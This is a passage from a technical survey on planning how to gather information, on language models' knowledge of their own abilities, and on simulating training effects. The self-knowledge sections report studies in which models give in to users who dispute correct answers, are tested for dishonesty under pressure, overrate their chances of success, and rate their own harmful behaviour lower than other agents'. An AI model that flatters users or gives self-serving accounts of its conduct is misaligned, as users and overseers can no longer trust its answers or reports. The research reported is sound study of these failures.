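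The two-bit problem breaks the condition because asking for B is worth 0 bits before A is known and 1 bit afterwards. The same questions satisfy the condition if they are scored by the share of hypotheses they rule out. The answer about A rules out two of the four possible pairs of bits, and the answer about B then rules out one more. Golovin and Krause prove that scoring by the probability of the hypotheses ruled out is always adaptive submodular. This result covers many diagnosis problems, in which a doctor or mechanic has to identify one fault from a known list.

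Without the condition, the guarantee no longer holds. For some problems, no efficient method can guarantee an approximation factor much smaller than the number of items. So it is worth checking whether any question makes another more valuable before using lookahead.

### Putting the learner's beliefs inside the plan

A planner for such problems has to include its own later learning in the plan. The standard way to do this is to use a Bayes-adaptive decision process. An ordinary decision process describes the state of the world, the actions available, the rewards, and the probability of each next state. The Bayes-adaptive version adds the agent's belief to the state. Each action then moves the agent from one combination of world state and belief to another, and Bayes' rule determines the new belief.

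The best action satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting well later. In the form that Sorg and colleagues use, it is

Q(s, b, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, b′, a′)

Here Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in world state s with belief b and chooses as well as possible from then on. R_b is the immediate reward, averaged over the worlds the agent thinks possible. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability under the current belief. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The belief b′ is what the agent would believe after seeing s′.

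The value of learning enters only through b′. If a programmer replaces b′ with b, the system plans as though its beliefs never change, which is the shortcut described earlier.

In the two-bit problem the world never changes, so planning only has to track the system's beliefs. If a right guess at the end earns one point, with no discount, we can work out the value of each question backwards from the last one. With one question left, a system that knows A can ask for B and be certain of the point. A system that has only the hint can expect at most 0.6 points, whatever it asks. Asking for A first is therefore worth 1 point and taking the hint first is worth 0.6, so A is the better first question under the equation, even though A alone gives no information about the target.

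The same equation can serve an agent whose only goal is to learn, if the reward depends on the agent's belief. In *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, Barenboim and Indelman (2022) use a reward that is a weighted sum of an ordinary reward and the entropy of the belief. In their test task, a vehicle must reach a goal while using beacons to reduce uncertainty about its position.

As before, the difficulty is the amount of computation required. With ten questions and two possible answers to each, a five-step plan has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible paths, and each additional step multiplies that number by twenty. Forbidding repeated questions still leaves about 970,000 paths. A greedy system would simulate only twenty answers before each question, or a hundred over the five steps.

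Every point in the tree also needs its own belief, and measuring the entropy of a belief can be slow. Planners often represent a belief by a set of sampled possibilities, and standard estimates of its entropy take time proportional to the square of the number of samples. Barenboim and Indelman reduce this time by grouping possible answers and measuring the entropy once per group. They prove that the resulting error in the expected entropy at each step is at most the logarithm of the group's size. They split groups only until one action is certain to be the best, so the planner makes the same choice as it would without grouping. This saved little time with five samples per belief, but more as the number of samples rose. The tree still multiplies at each step, though, so longer plans require a method that doesn't build the whole tree.

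### Sampling possible futures

BAMCP, short for Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, explores only the promising parts of the tree. It comes from Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Before each real action it runs many simulations, each in four steps:

1. Draw one complete possible world from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Act in that world, starting from the present situation. At points the search has visited before, take the action with the highest average result so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
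3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a cheap default rule.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. It then sees what really happens, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and starts again.

The planner doesn't update its beliefs inside a simulation, but the simulations that reach each branch of the tree reflect the updated belief. If the planner draws 1,000 worlds for the earlier hypothesis, which has probability 0.30, the hypothesis is true in about 300 of them, and the test is positive in about 270 of those. The hypothesis is false in the other 700, and the test is positive in about 140 of those. True worlds therefore make up 270 / 410, or 0.66, of the simulations that reach the "positive" branch, which matches the belief that Bayes' rule gives.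 When the planner evaluates later steps in that branch, it averages over the right mixture of worlds. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds at every point in the tree, and that with enough simulations the method converges on the best plan for the agent's starting beliefs. They have no guarantee about how many simulations are enough.

The program also generates each part of a simulated world only when the simulation reaches it, so it doesn't spend time on parts the simulation never visits. This made planning 35 times as fast in a maze task.

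The researchers compared BAMCP with other methods on four tasks: a nine-state loop, two grids with a single rewarding square, and a 264-state maze with three flags to collect. They limited planning time to between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step and scored each method by its total reward.

| Method | Loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
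| Fixed belief plus a bonus for novelty | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| Several sampled worlds, combined optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| Tree search with belief updates at each point | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |

The second row shows the shortcut of planning as though beliefs never change and adding a bonus to compensate. It almost matched BAMCP on the loop, but earned less than a third as much on the larger grid and less than a fifth as much in the maze. The researchers tuned the rival methods separately for each task but kept BAMCP's settings fixed. Some of BAMCP's lead may come from its default rule, which the agent learned from real experience, rather than from lookahead. Lookahead alone doesn't guarantee good results. The method in the last row also searches over future beliefs, but in a maze it has to expand the tree all the way to the solution before its estimates become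 useful.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014), a later paper by the same researchers, isolates one weakness of planning without future beliefs. It studies Thompson sampling, a popular method in which the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs, takes the best action for that world, and repeats this at every step. If the agent starts in the middle of a corridor and knows that there is a reward at one end but not which, Thompson sampling in effect flips a coin at each step, so the agent wanders back and forth. When each end is ten steps away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one of them. An agent that plans over its future beliefs picks a direction and reaches that end in ten steps.

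Their more realistic test used records of 8,124 mushrooms. The agent sees a mushroom's 22 attributes, such as its colour and odour, and eats or ignores it. Eating an edible one earns 5 points and eating a poisonous one loses 15, so eating a random mushroom loses 4.6 points on average. The agent can find out whether a mushroom is edible only by eating it. BAMCP ended with a positive score even when it started with no examples, although the mushrooms did not fit the statistical model it used. Thompson sampling with the same model did worse, and free labelled examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers suspect that Thompson sampling was too optimistic about unfamiliar mushrooms, which is a serious problem when a poisonous mushroom loses three times as many points as an edible one earns.

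### Training a policy before the questions begin

BAMCP plans afresh before each action, which is awkward when a person is waiting for the next question, as in an adaptive survey. Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), by Foster and colleagues, does the planning beforehand by training a neural network to choose the next question from the questions and answers so far.

Training takes place entirely in simulation. The program draws a possible truth from the starting beliefs, the network chooses a question, and a statistical model generates an answer. This continues until the questions run out. The program then scores the whole sequence and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring sequences more likely. It repeats this for many possible truths.

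The score is the total information gained between the first belief and the last. The researchers prove that this equals the sum of the expected gains at each step, so the program never has to calculate the beliefs in between. A question that is useless by itself can still raise the score by making a later question informative. In the two-bit problem, asking for A and then B would score 0 + 1, while any sequence that starts with the hint would score 0.03.

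Computing the exact score would require averaging over every possible truth. DAD uses an estimate that compares how well the real truth explains the simulated answers with how well L randomly drawn alternatives do:

score = log [ P(answers | truth) / average P(answers | hypothesis) ]

The average includes the truth and the L alternatives. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true information gain, and it gets closer as L grows. The estimate also can't exceed log(L + 1), so with 1,023 alternatives, no sequence can score more than 10 bits, however informative its questions are.

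The trained network chooses a question in milliseconds. It needs a model that can simulate answers and compute their probabilities. Such models exist for many physics and psychology experiments but not for most open-ended research.

DAD's network has to learn both how to summarise the answers so far and what to ask next. Huang and colleagues separate these tasks in a method called POLAR. They start with a network that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from small tables of data. Given the results so far and a candidate question, this network produces a list of internal numbers on which its prediction depends. A second, much smaller network uses those numbers and the number of questions remaining to score the candidate.

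The internal numbers act as an approximate belief state. The researchers tested this on a task where the system must locate two hidden sources from noisy measurements. They trained a decoder to recover the sources' positions from the internal numbers after 30 measurements. Its typical error was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for guessing from the starting beliefs alone, and it did as well as a decoder given the raw measurements.

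A standard test for these methods is to infer a person's economic preferences by asking which of two baskets of goods they prefer. The scores below are lower-bound estimates of the total information gained, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Method | After 100,000 training samples | After 1 million | Best reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | – | – | 9.18 |
| DAD | 9.54 | 11.46 | 12.87 |
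| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 11.04 | 12.32 | 14.19 |
| POLAR | 11.15 | 13.10 | 14.11 |

With the smaller budget, DAD did barely better than asking random questions. POLAR's main advantage is that it learns faster, since the reinforcement-learning policy eventually caught up. On the source-location task, POLAR beat DAD's best result with a thousandth of the training samples. POLAR takes about 0.03 seconds to choose a question, which is a hundred times as long as DAD but still too short for a person answering a survey to notice.

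The pretrained network accounts for much of this. In a separate test, where the system chose which points of a curve to measure, replacing the pretrained network with a random one raised the final prediction error from 0.09 to 0.56. Letting the question-choosing part retrain the predictor also made results much worse, because the noisy trial-and-error signal disrupted what the predictor had learned.

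But none of this measures lookahead. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues trained POLAR to maximise the immediate gain from each question, so it learned a very good greedy rule.

### Exploring inside a learned model

BAMCP and DAD both start with a model of the world that someone has written down. An agent that sees only camera images has no such model and must learn one. Plan2Explore is a method for this case. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) contrasts it with earlier methods, which calculated how novel an observation was only after the agent had reached it. An agent trained that way repeats the behaviour that took it somewhere new last time, even though that place is no longer new.

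The agent in *Plan2Explore* (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020) looks for novelty in advance. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, on everything it has seen so far. It also trains a group of smaller networks to make the same kind of prediction. Where the smaller networks disagree, the agent has something to learn, which is the idea behind BALD. The agent then practises inside the world model until it has a policy that leads to the greatest expected disagreement over an imagined sequence. It follows this policy in the real environment, adds the new images to its data, and retrains the model.

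The researchers tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, including walking, balancing and handling simple objects. For the first million steps it received no task and no reward, and it learned to jump, run and flip. The researchers then gave it a task, and it used its world model to work out a policy in imagination. It solved most of the tasks they tried, and after further practice it performed about as well as an agent that had received the task's rewards from the start.

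That is strong evidence that exploring first can prepare an agent for tasks nobody has specified yet, but weaker evidence for the value of planning itself. Rybkin and colleagues gave the rival exploration methods the same world model and planner to make the comparison fair. Plan2Explore's lead over them therefore shows that disagreement is a better measure of novelty, but reveals little about how much the planning contributed.

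### Predicted and actual changes in belief

Plan2Explore plans where the agent will go without predicting how its knowledge will change along the way. Its group of networks stays fixed while the agent imagines a sequence, so a second visit to the same unfamiliar place looks as informative as the first. Many robotics methods make the same simplification, often implicitly.

*Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates two functions, which can differ. One describes how the agent's belief changes when an observation arrives, and the other describes how the planner predicts it will change. The paper proves that the most common measure of information in this kind of planning is a special case of a more general one. Deriving the common measure requires assuming, among other things, that the predicted belief never changes during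 the plan.

This assumption can make a plan look better or worse than it is. For a belief of 0.30, the test removes 0.33 bits on average. If the plan is to run it twice, a planner with a fixed belief counts 0.33 bits each time, or 0.66 in total. The second run actually removes only about 0.20 bits, because the first has already reduced the uncertainty, so the true total is 0.53. In the two-bit problem, the planner underestimates the plan instead. A and B are each worth 0 under its current belief, so asking for both appears worthless. A planner that scores every step with its current belief would therefore still take the hint, even if it adds up several steps.

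In practice, frequent replanning limits the damage. Palafox and colleagues use the fixed-belief measure in their experiments, but their agents carry out only the first action of each plan, update the belief on the real observation, and plan again. They tested the agents on a vehicle moving in a plane, a pendulum, and two chases in which the agent being pursued had to work out its pursuer's strategy. Agents that sought information made more accurate estimates and better predictions on new data than agents that acted at random or only pursued the task. In one of the chases, an agent that only fled learned more than one that moved at random, perhaps because the manoeuvres that help it escape also reveal how the pursuer reacts. The experiments did not compare planning ahead with choosing greedily.

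Even a planner that predicts changes in belief may predict them wrongly. Suppose a language model, once told both bits, is right only 55% of the time about whether they differ. A planner that assumes perfect updating would value asking for both bits at 1 point, but that is really worth only 0.55, less than the hint's 0.6. Searching over many plans can make such errors worse, as a later section explains.

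### How much lookahead gains over greedy choice

The cleanest measurement comes from an additional experiment by Huang and colleagues. A pendulum hangs at rest with three uncertain properties: the strength of the force pulling it back to the bottom, the damping, and how strongly it responds to a motor. At each of 50 steps, the system chooses how hard the motor turns the pendulum. The pendulum's first movement from rest shows only how it responds to the motor. To learn about the other two properties, the system must first get the pendulum swinging, even though it learns little from those early pushes themselves.

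The researchers trained the same network twice with the same budget. In one version, each push received credit only for the information it produced immediately. In the other, it also received credit for everything the system learned afterwards.

| How the system chose its pushes | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.39 |
| Credit for immediate information only | 2.39 |
| Credit for all later information | 3.96 |

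Lookahead raised the total by 66%, or about 2.3 bits, which was a larger gain than the greedy policy had made over random pushes. The averages come from 2,000 simulated runs and have standard errors of 0.04 or less, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested a case closer to the two-bit example. They built artificial prediction tasks in which some pairs of measurements were informative only in combination, and compared a greedy policy with one they trained to do well two measurements ahead. The lookahead policy made better predictions, especially later in the sequence. It also did better on tasks where greedy choice should have been enough, so some of its advantage may come from the training method.

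In other problems, planning ahead gains very little. In one of the problems that Guez and colleagues used to check BAMCP, one machine always gives 0.5 points and another gives 1 point with an unknown probability, which the agent estimates at 47%. A greedy agent always chooses the first machine. The best plan is to try the second, because the agent can stay with it if it turns out to be good and switch back if it doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.95, this improves the expected total by less than 1%. BAMCP needed a great many simulations to find the right choice in such close cases.

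The large gains came where an early action changed what the agent could learn or reach later, as with the pendulum and the maze. Many choices of what to label or read don't have this property, since asking about one scan leaves all the others available. Lookahead can still help there if two items are informative only together, but someone has to decide how far ahead to look. Two steps are enough for a pair of bits. If the target depended in the same way on three bits, any two of them would reveal nothing about it, and a two-step planner would choose the hint just as a greedy one does. Scoring the whole sequence, as DAD does, avoids setting a depth but makes training harder. Huang and colleagues used immediate credit in their main experiments partly because it gives a less noisy training signal, and switched to full credit for the pendulum, where early pushes help only later.

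## What language models can tell about their own knowledge

Every planning method described so far starts from an estimate of what the learner already knows. A belief state contains that estimate, but a language model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, where nobody can directly see the gaps. The easiest way to look for them is to ask the model. Researchers have measured how accurate its answers are but disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

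### Calibration and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well a predictor's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model correctly answers nine of ten questions about common solvents and three of ten about rare ones. If it gave every answer a 60% chance of being right, it would be calibrated, since it got 12 of the 20 right, but its predictions would be the same for both topics. If it gave its answers a 95% chance for common solvents and 75% for rare ones, it would be overconfident by 25 percentage points on average, but its predictions would show which topic it knows less well.

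The usual measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is called AUROC, but "ranking score" describes it better. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The first set of predictions scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.81.

A planner that only needs to decide which topic to study first can use the second set as it is. But a planner that studies any topic on which it expects to score below 70% would study nothing, because the estimate for rare solvents is 75%, even though the model gets most of those questions wrong. A record of past results can correct this by showing that the model is right 90% of the time when its estimate is 95%, and 30% of the time when its estimate is 75%. Such a record can't correct the first set, because every question in it has the same estimate.

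### Three kinds of self-prediction

A model can judge whether an answer it has already given is right, and it can predict whether it will succeed before it tries. It can also predict how it would answer if something about its situation changed, which is the closest of the three to simulating future knowledge.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models can judge their own answers and predict whether they know an answer. For the first test, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. It judged better when it first saw several of its own attempts. For the second, the researchers trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer from the question alone. These models did well on questions like those in their training, and the skill partly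 carried over to other subjects, such as from trivia to mathematics and code, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that the model's estimate of its chance of knowing the answer to a trivia question rose when they added a relevant source text. Hints for mathematical word problems had the same effect. The researchers had trained the estimate only on questions without this extra material, so the model had not simply learned which topics it was good at, and its estimate responded to a change in what it knew.

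### Predicting success before trying

Current models attempt tasks that take hundreds of steps, and many different steps can lead to a solution. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at any point as the probability that the whole task will succeed, rather than the probability that the latest step is correct.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be badly stated or already solved, which left 87.

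| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine conjectures, although its own probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. Its ranking score was still 0.71. It solved 24% of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 7% of the rest, so someone with time for only a few would have done well to start with those it rated most likely. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof.

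The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model picked these conjectures because they looked solvable, and anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will tend to pick ones they have overrated. But a system planning its own learning picks items the same way, so its estimates would be inflated too.

Overconfidence also appears when the model doesn't choose the tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) had models from three families predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next.

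To test whether experience helps, the researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and got only a little better at telling which tasks they could do. Even after seeing themselves fail half the time, all the models still predicted success rates above 50%.

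Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions roughly made sense given their own probability estimates. The losses came from errors in those estimates. A learner that overrates its knowledge would go wrong in the same way, by skipping material it needs.

### Is a finished answer easier to judge?

Judging finished work seems easier than predicting success in advance, because the judge has more information. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 software-repair tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another estimated its chance of success, either from the task and existing code alone or after inspecting the finished repair.

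| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the repair | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing the repair than after. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain each difference, but there is no sign that seeing the repair helped. A tidy-looking repair may have made the models more confident and led them to give less weight to what made the task hard.

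Asking the judge to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the ranking didn't improve. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated that model far better by fitting a simple curve from its stated probabilities to the actual results. But with a ranking score of 0.58, the corrected predictions would mostly be close to 35% for every task, so they would reflect how often the model fails overall but give little indication of which tasks it fails.

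Models differ a good deal in both abilities. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on tasks that require operating a computer through typed commands. On one set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 points. On one task from a harder set, the small model estimated an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

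The researchers also had each model pick the best of 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at each of the 100 tasks. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen's pick 54%, and GLM's pick 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%. The small model often produced a correct solution but failed to recognise it. If such a model chose its study material by judging its past answers, it would miss many of its mistakes.

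### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model's accurate prediction about itself might reflect only general knowledge. Almost any model can guess, for example, that advanced mathematics is harder for language models than spelling. Researchers disagree about whether models also have privileged access, which is information about their own workings that they can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot.

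Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with twelve model set-ups from six laboratories on nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, dishonesty under pressure and the ability to answer exam questions. In one evaluation, a user disagrees with a model's correct answer, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in for each academic subject. The model then predicts its own rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

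They varied how much information the model received and compared its predictions about itself with predictions from other sources.

| Information supplied | Prediction about itself | Compared with | Score of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | Same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
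| The exact test questions | 0.24 | Same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The last comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. A cleaner test is to check whose behaviour each model's predictions match. They matched the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, so hardly anything in them was specific to the model answering.

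Self-prediction failed both where models behaved alike and where they differed. On exam questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was particular to a model, so there was little specific to predict. But that share reached 97% on tests of agents following a company's policies, and self-prediction failed there too. Naming the model did affect its answers on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

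When models saw only a description and not the exam questions, their predictions of which subjects they would do badly in had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual results. Seeing the questions raised the correlation to 0.43. The average of other models' scores was a better predictor of a model's results, with a correlation of 0.83. A system looking for gaps in its knowledge of standard subjects would therefore do better to check where similar models fail than to rely on its own predictions.

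### Training models to predict themselves

Those results describe models not trained for the purpose, and training can make a large difference. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic's fellowship programme trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. In one case they describe, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

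An automated investigator ran thousands of such experiments. In each, it found odd behaviour in a model's answers, edited the prompt and sampled new answers. Each experiment became a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The researchers trained one model on about 37,000 questions about itself and another on about 40,000. Both improved substantially on new questions and did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations but had no special training.

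The skill also carried over to different kinds of tests, though unevenly. In one test, a user asks whether someone in a story behaved badly and adds an opinion, and the model must say whether removing the opinion would change its verdict. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it correctly said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly said yes in 9% of the others. On exam questions with a planted hint, it correctly detected the hint's influence in 83% of cases but wrongly reported an influence in 53% of the others.

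To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of about 24,000 questions about Qwen, then trained both on an equally large set about Llama. A model with privileged access should have been better than the other at predicting itself, but neither model was.

Earlier evidence pointed the other way. Binder and colleagues, who devised this kind of comparison, trained models to predict properties of their own responses to single prompts and interpreted the results as evidence of privileged access. According to Karvonen and colleagues, however, Binder's team found no privileged access when the question was whether a planted hint had changed an answer. Li and colleagues did find it in that setting, using the same two models as Karvonen's team. The effect may be fragile, and it may emerge only after a model has learned the general pattern of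 its behaviour, which would take more data when the questions are as varied as Karvonen's.

An experiment by Blandfort and Pawar helps reconcile these findings. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 30,000 examples in Binder's style, and its accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 46% to 74%. Its ability to describe its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while reading a single prompt, but that no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. A model might therefore have privileged access to its next answer but not to which subjects it knows badly.

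Training a model to describe itself also changes the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own tendencies, those tendencies shifted, so a trained model partly described how it had behaved before the training. The shift was small for Gemma-4-31B, whose self-predictions became very accurate, and about five times as large for Llama-3.3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues avoided most of the shift by penalising changes in ordinary answers during training, but this did not improve the self-predictions.

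A planner may not need the learner to have privileged access to its own knowledge. If an outside model can predict what the learner knows as well as the learner can from the same records, the planner can use that model as its predictor and leave the learner unchanged. The planner still needs the records, which come from testing the learner.

### Networks that experiment on themselves

A system could also collect those records by running experiments on itself. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this self-interventional learning and tests it on an artificial network of 24 components, built so that each one's role was known in advance. The program switches off one or two components at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. It then trains a separate statistical model, the self-model, to predict the effect of switching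 off pairs it has not tried.

Every run began with the results for all 24 single components and added pairs chosen at random. As the number of pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. These are averages over 30 versions of the network. In a separate check, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs before training, which made the error five times as large. The self-model had therefore learned about particular components, not just the typical size of an effect.

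Choosing experiments with a heuristic worked no better than choosing them at random, and often worked worse when the program could try only a few pairs of components. The heuristic favoured pairs with similar connections, correlated activity and large individual effects. Tomaszewski suggests that choosing pairs that look informative can give the self-model an unrepresentative sample, which is also a problem in active learning. But the heuristic ignored the results of earlier pairs and, like the selection rule in the preference-training study, did not estimate expected information gain. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against methods that do estimate it.

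The self-model was most useful when the effect of switching off two components differed from the sum of their individual effects. Some components backed each other up, so switching off either one had little effect, but switching off both had a large one. The self-model identified many of these pairs but could not reliably identify pairs that worked only in combination. For most other pairs, adding the two individual effects predicted the combined effect much better than the self-model did.

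### From present knowledge to future knowledge

Most of these tests concern a model as it is now. A planner also needs to know how well the model would do after learning something. The prompt-editing experiments come closest to testing this, because adding a document to the context is an edit to the prompt. But in those experiments the model is asked whether its answer would change, not whether it would become correct, and it is told in advance what the edit is. In Kadavath and colleagues' test, the source text was already in the context when the model estimated its knowledge, so the model was assessing an update that had already happened.

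To test this directly, researchers could describe a document to a model without showing it and ask how many of a set of questions the model could answer after reading it. They would then supply the document and count the correct answers. Suppose the model expects to get 80% of the rare-solvent questions right after reading a handbook chapter and 50% after reading a review article, but gets 60% and 40%. The model overestimates both scores but correctly predicts that the handbook chapter will help more.

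Overconfidence about current knowledge would distort such forecasts in the other direction. A model that estimates its score on those questions at 75% can forecast a gain of at most 25 points from any document, although its true score of 30% leaves room to gain 70. It would then undervalue the material that covers its largest gap. Forecasting the effect of training on a dataset, which a later section covers, is harder still because training can change how the model describes itself as well as what it knows.

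## Computing what training data would teach a network

A reasoner with a belief state can use Bayes' rule to calculate what it would believe after each possible answer. Nobody can do the same for a network's weights, and training on every candidate takes too long, so researchers approximate the result. One approach is to fit a training simulator to records of earlier runs. The simulator models how training changes a network and takes less compute than the training itself. Another approach is to calculate each example's effect from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the network's loss. Both approaches belong to data attribution, which estimates how adding or removing training examples would change a trained model's behaviour.

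### Fitting a simulator to earlier runs

Simfluence, the simulator that Guu and colleagues introduced in 2023, answers questions of this form: if a model trained on these examples in this order, what would its loss on a particular test example be after each step? The user gives the planned order and the starting loss, and the simulator returns the whole predicted curve in milliseconds. Its rule for each step is

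loss after the step = α × loss before the step + β

α and β depend on the batch, the group of examples the network trains on in that step. If α is 0.5 and β is −2.1, training on the batch halves the loss and then lowers it by 2.1. Each example has its own multiplier A and shift B, and the simulator adds these up over the batch to get α and β.

The values of A and B come from records of past training runs, which must show which examples the network trained on at each step and how the test loss changed. Suppose training used one example at a time and one example came up twice. The loss fell from 4.0 to 2.5 one time and from 2.0 to 1.5 the other. The straight line through these two points is 0.5 × loss + 0.5, so A and B are both 0.5. The simulator would predict that the same example lowers a loss of 3.0 to 2.0, and that repeating it will never bring the loss below 1.0. Two appearances are the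 bare minimum, and more are needed in practice because real losses are noisy. Guu and colleagues found that 20 to 60 training steps for every example in the pool were more than enough. Each test example needs its own simulator.

The multiplier lets the simulator represent redundancy. Suppose two training examples each halve the loss and have no shift. Starting from a loss of 100, whichever comes first reduces it to 50, and the other reduces it to 25. The later example removes only 25 points because the earlier one has already lowered the loss. An additive score gives each example a fixed number, so if that number is 50 points for each, the predicted loss after both is zero.

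If two examples each halve the loss, a loss of 100 falls to 25 in either order. Order matters when one example halves the loss and another subtracts a fixed amount, such as 20. Halving first takes the loss from 100 to 50 to 30, while subtracting first takes it from 100 to 80 to 40. Additive scores predict the same final loss for both orders.

Additive scores can also mislead someone choosing data. Influence functions, a widely used additive method, split credit evenly among redundant examples. If a hundred examples teach the same essential fact, each one may rank below a single example that teaches something minor but unique, so someone who kept only the top-ranked data could throw out all hundred.

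To test the simulator, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model 32 times on each of two tasks. Each run used 64 examples, drawn at random from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulator to 22 runs and used it to predict the other ten. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses.

| Method | Choosing the likelier next sentence | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
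|---|---|---|
| Additive, estimated from gradients at ten points in training | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Additive, fitted to observed losses | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Multiply and shift | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In these runs, fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights instead, the correlation for the full simulator ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, depending on the model and task.

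These correlations are less useful to a planner than they look. They compare test examples within a single run, so a simulator could score well just by learning which ones usually end up with a high loss. A planner has to compare different sets of training data, but the training sets in this test overlapped heavily because the runs drew on the same small pool.

A more serious limit is that the simulator has an A and a B only for examples that appeared in past runs. It can help find a better order for those examples or identify which to drop, but it can't score a document the network has never trained on. Guu and colleagues suggest removing this limit by using another network to compute A and B from each example's content, but they left that for later work.

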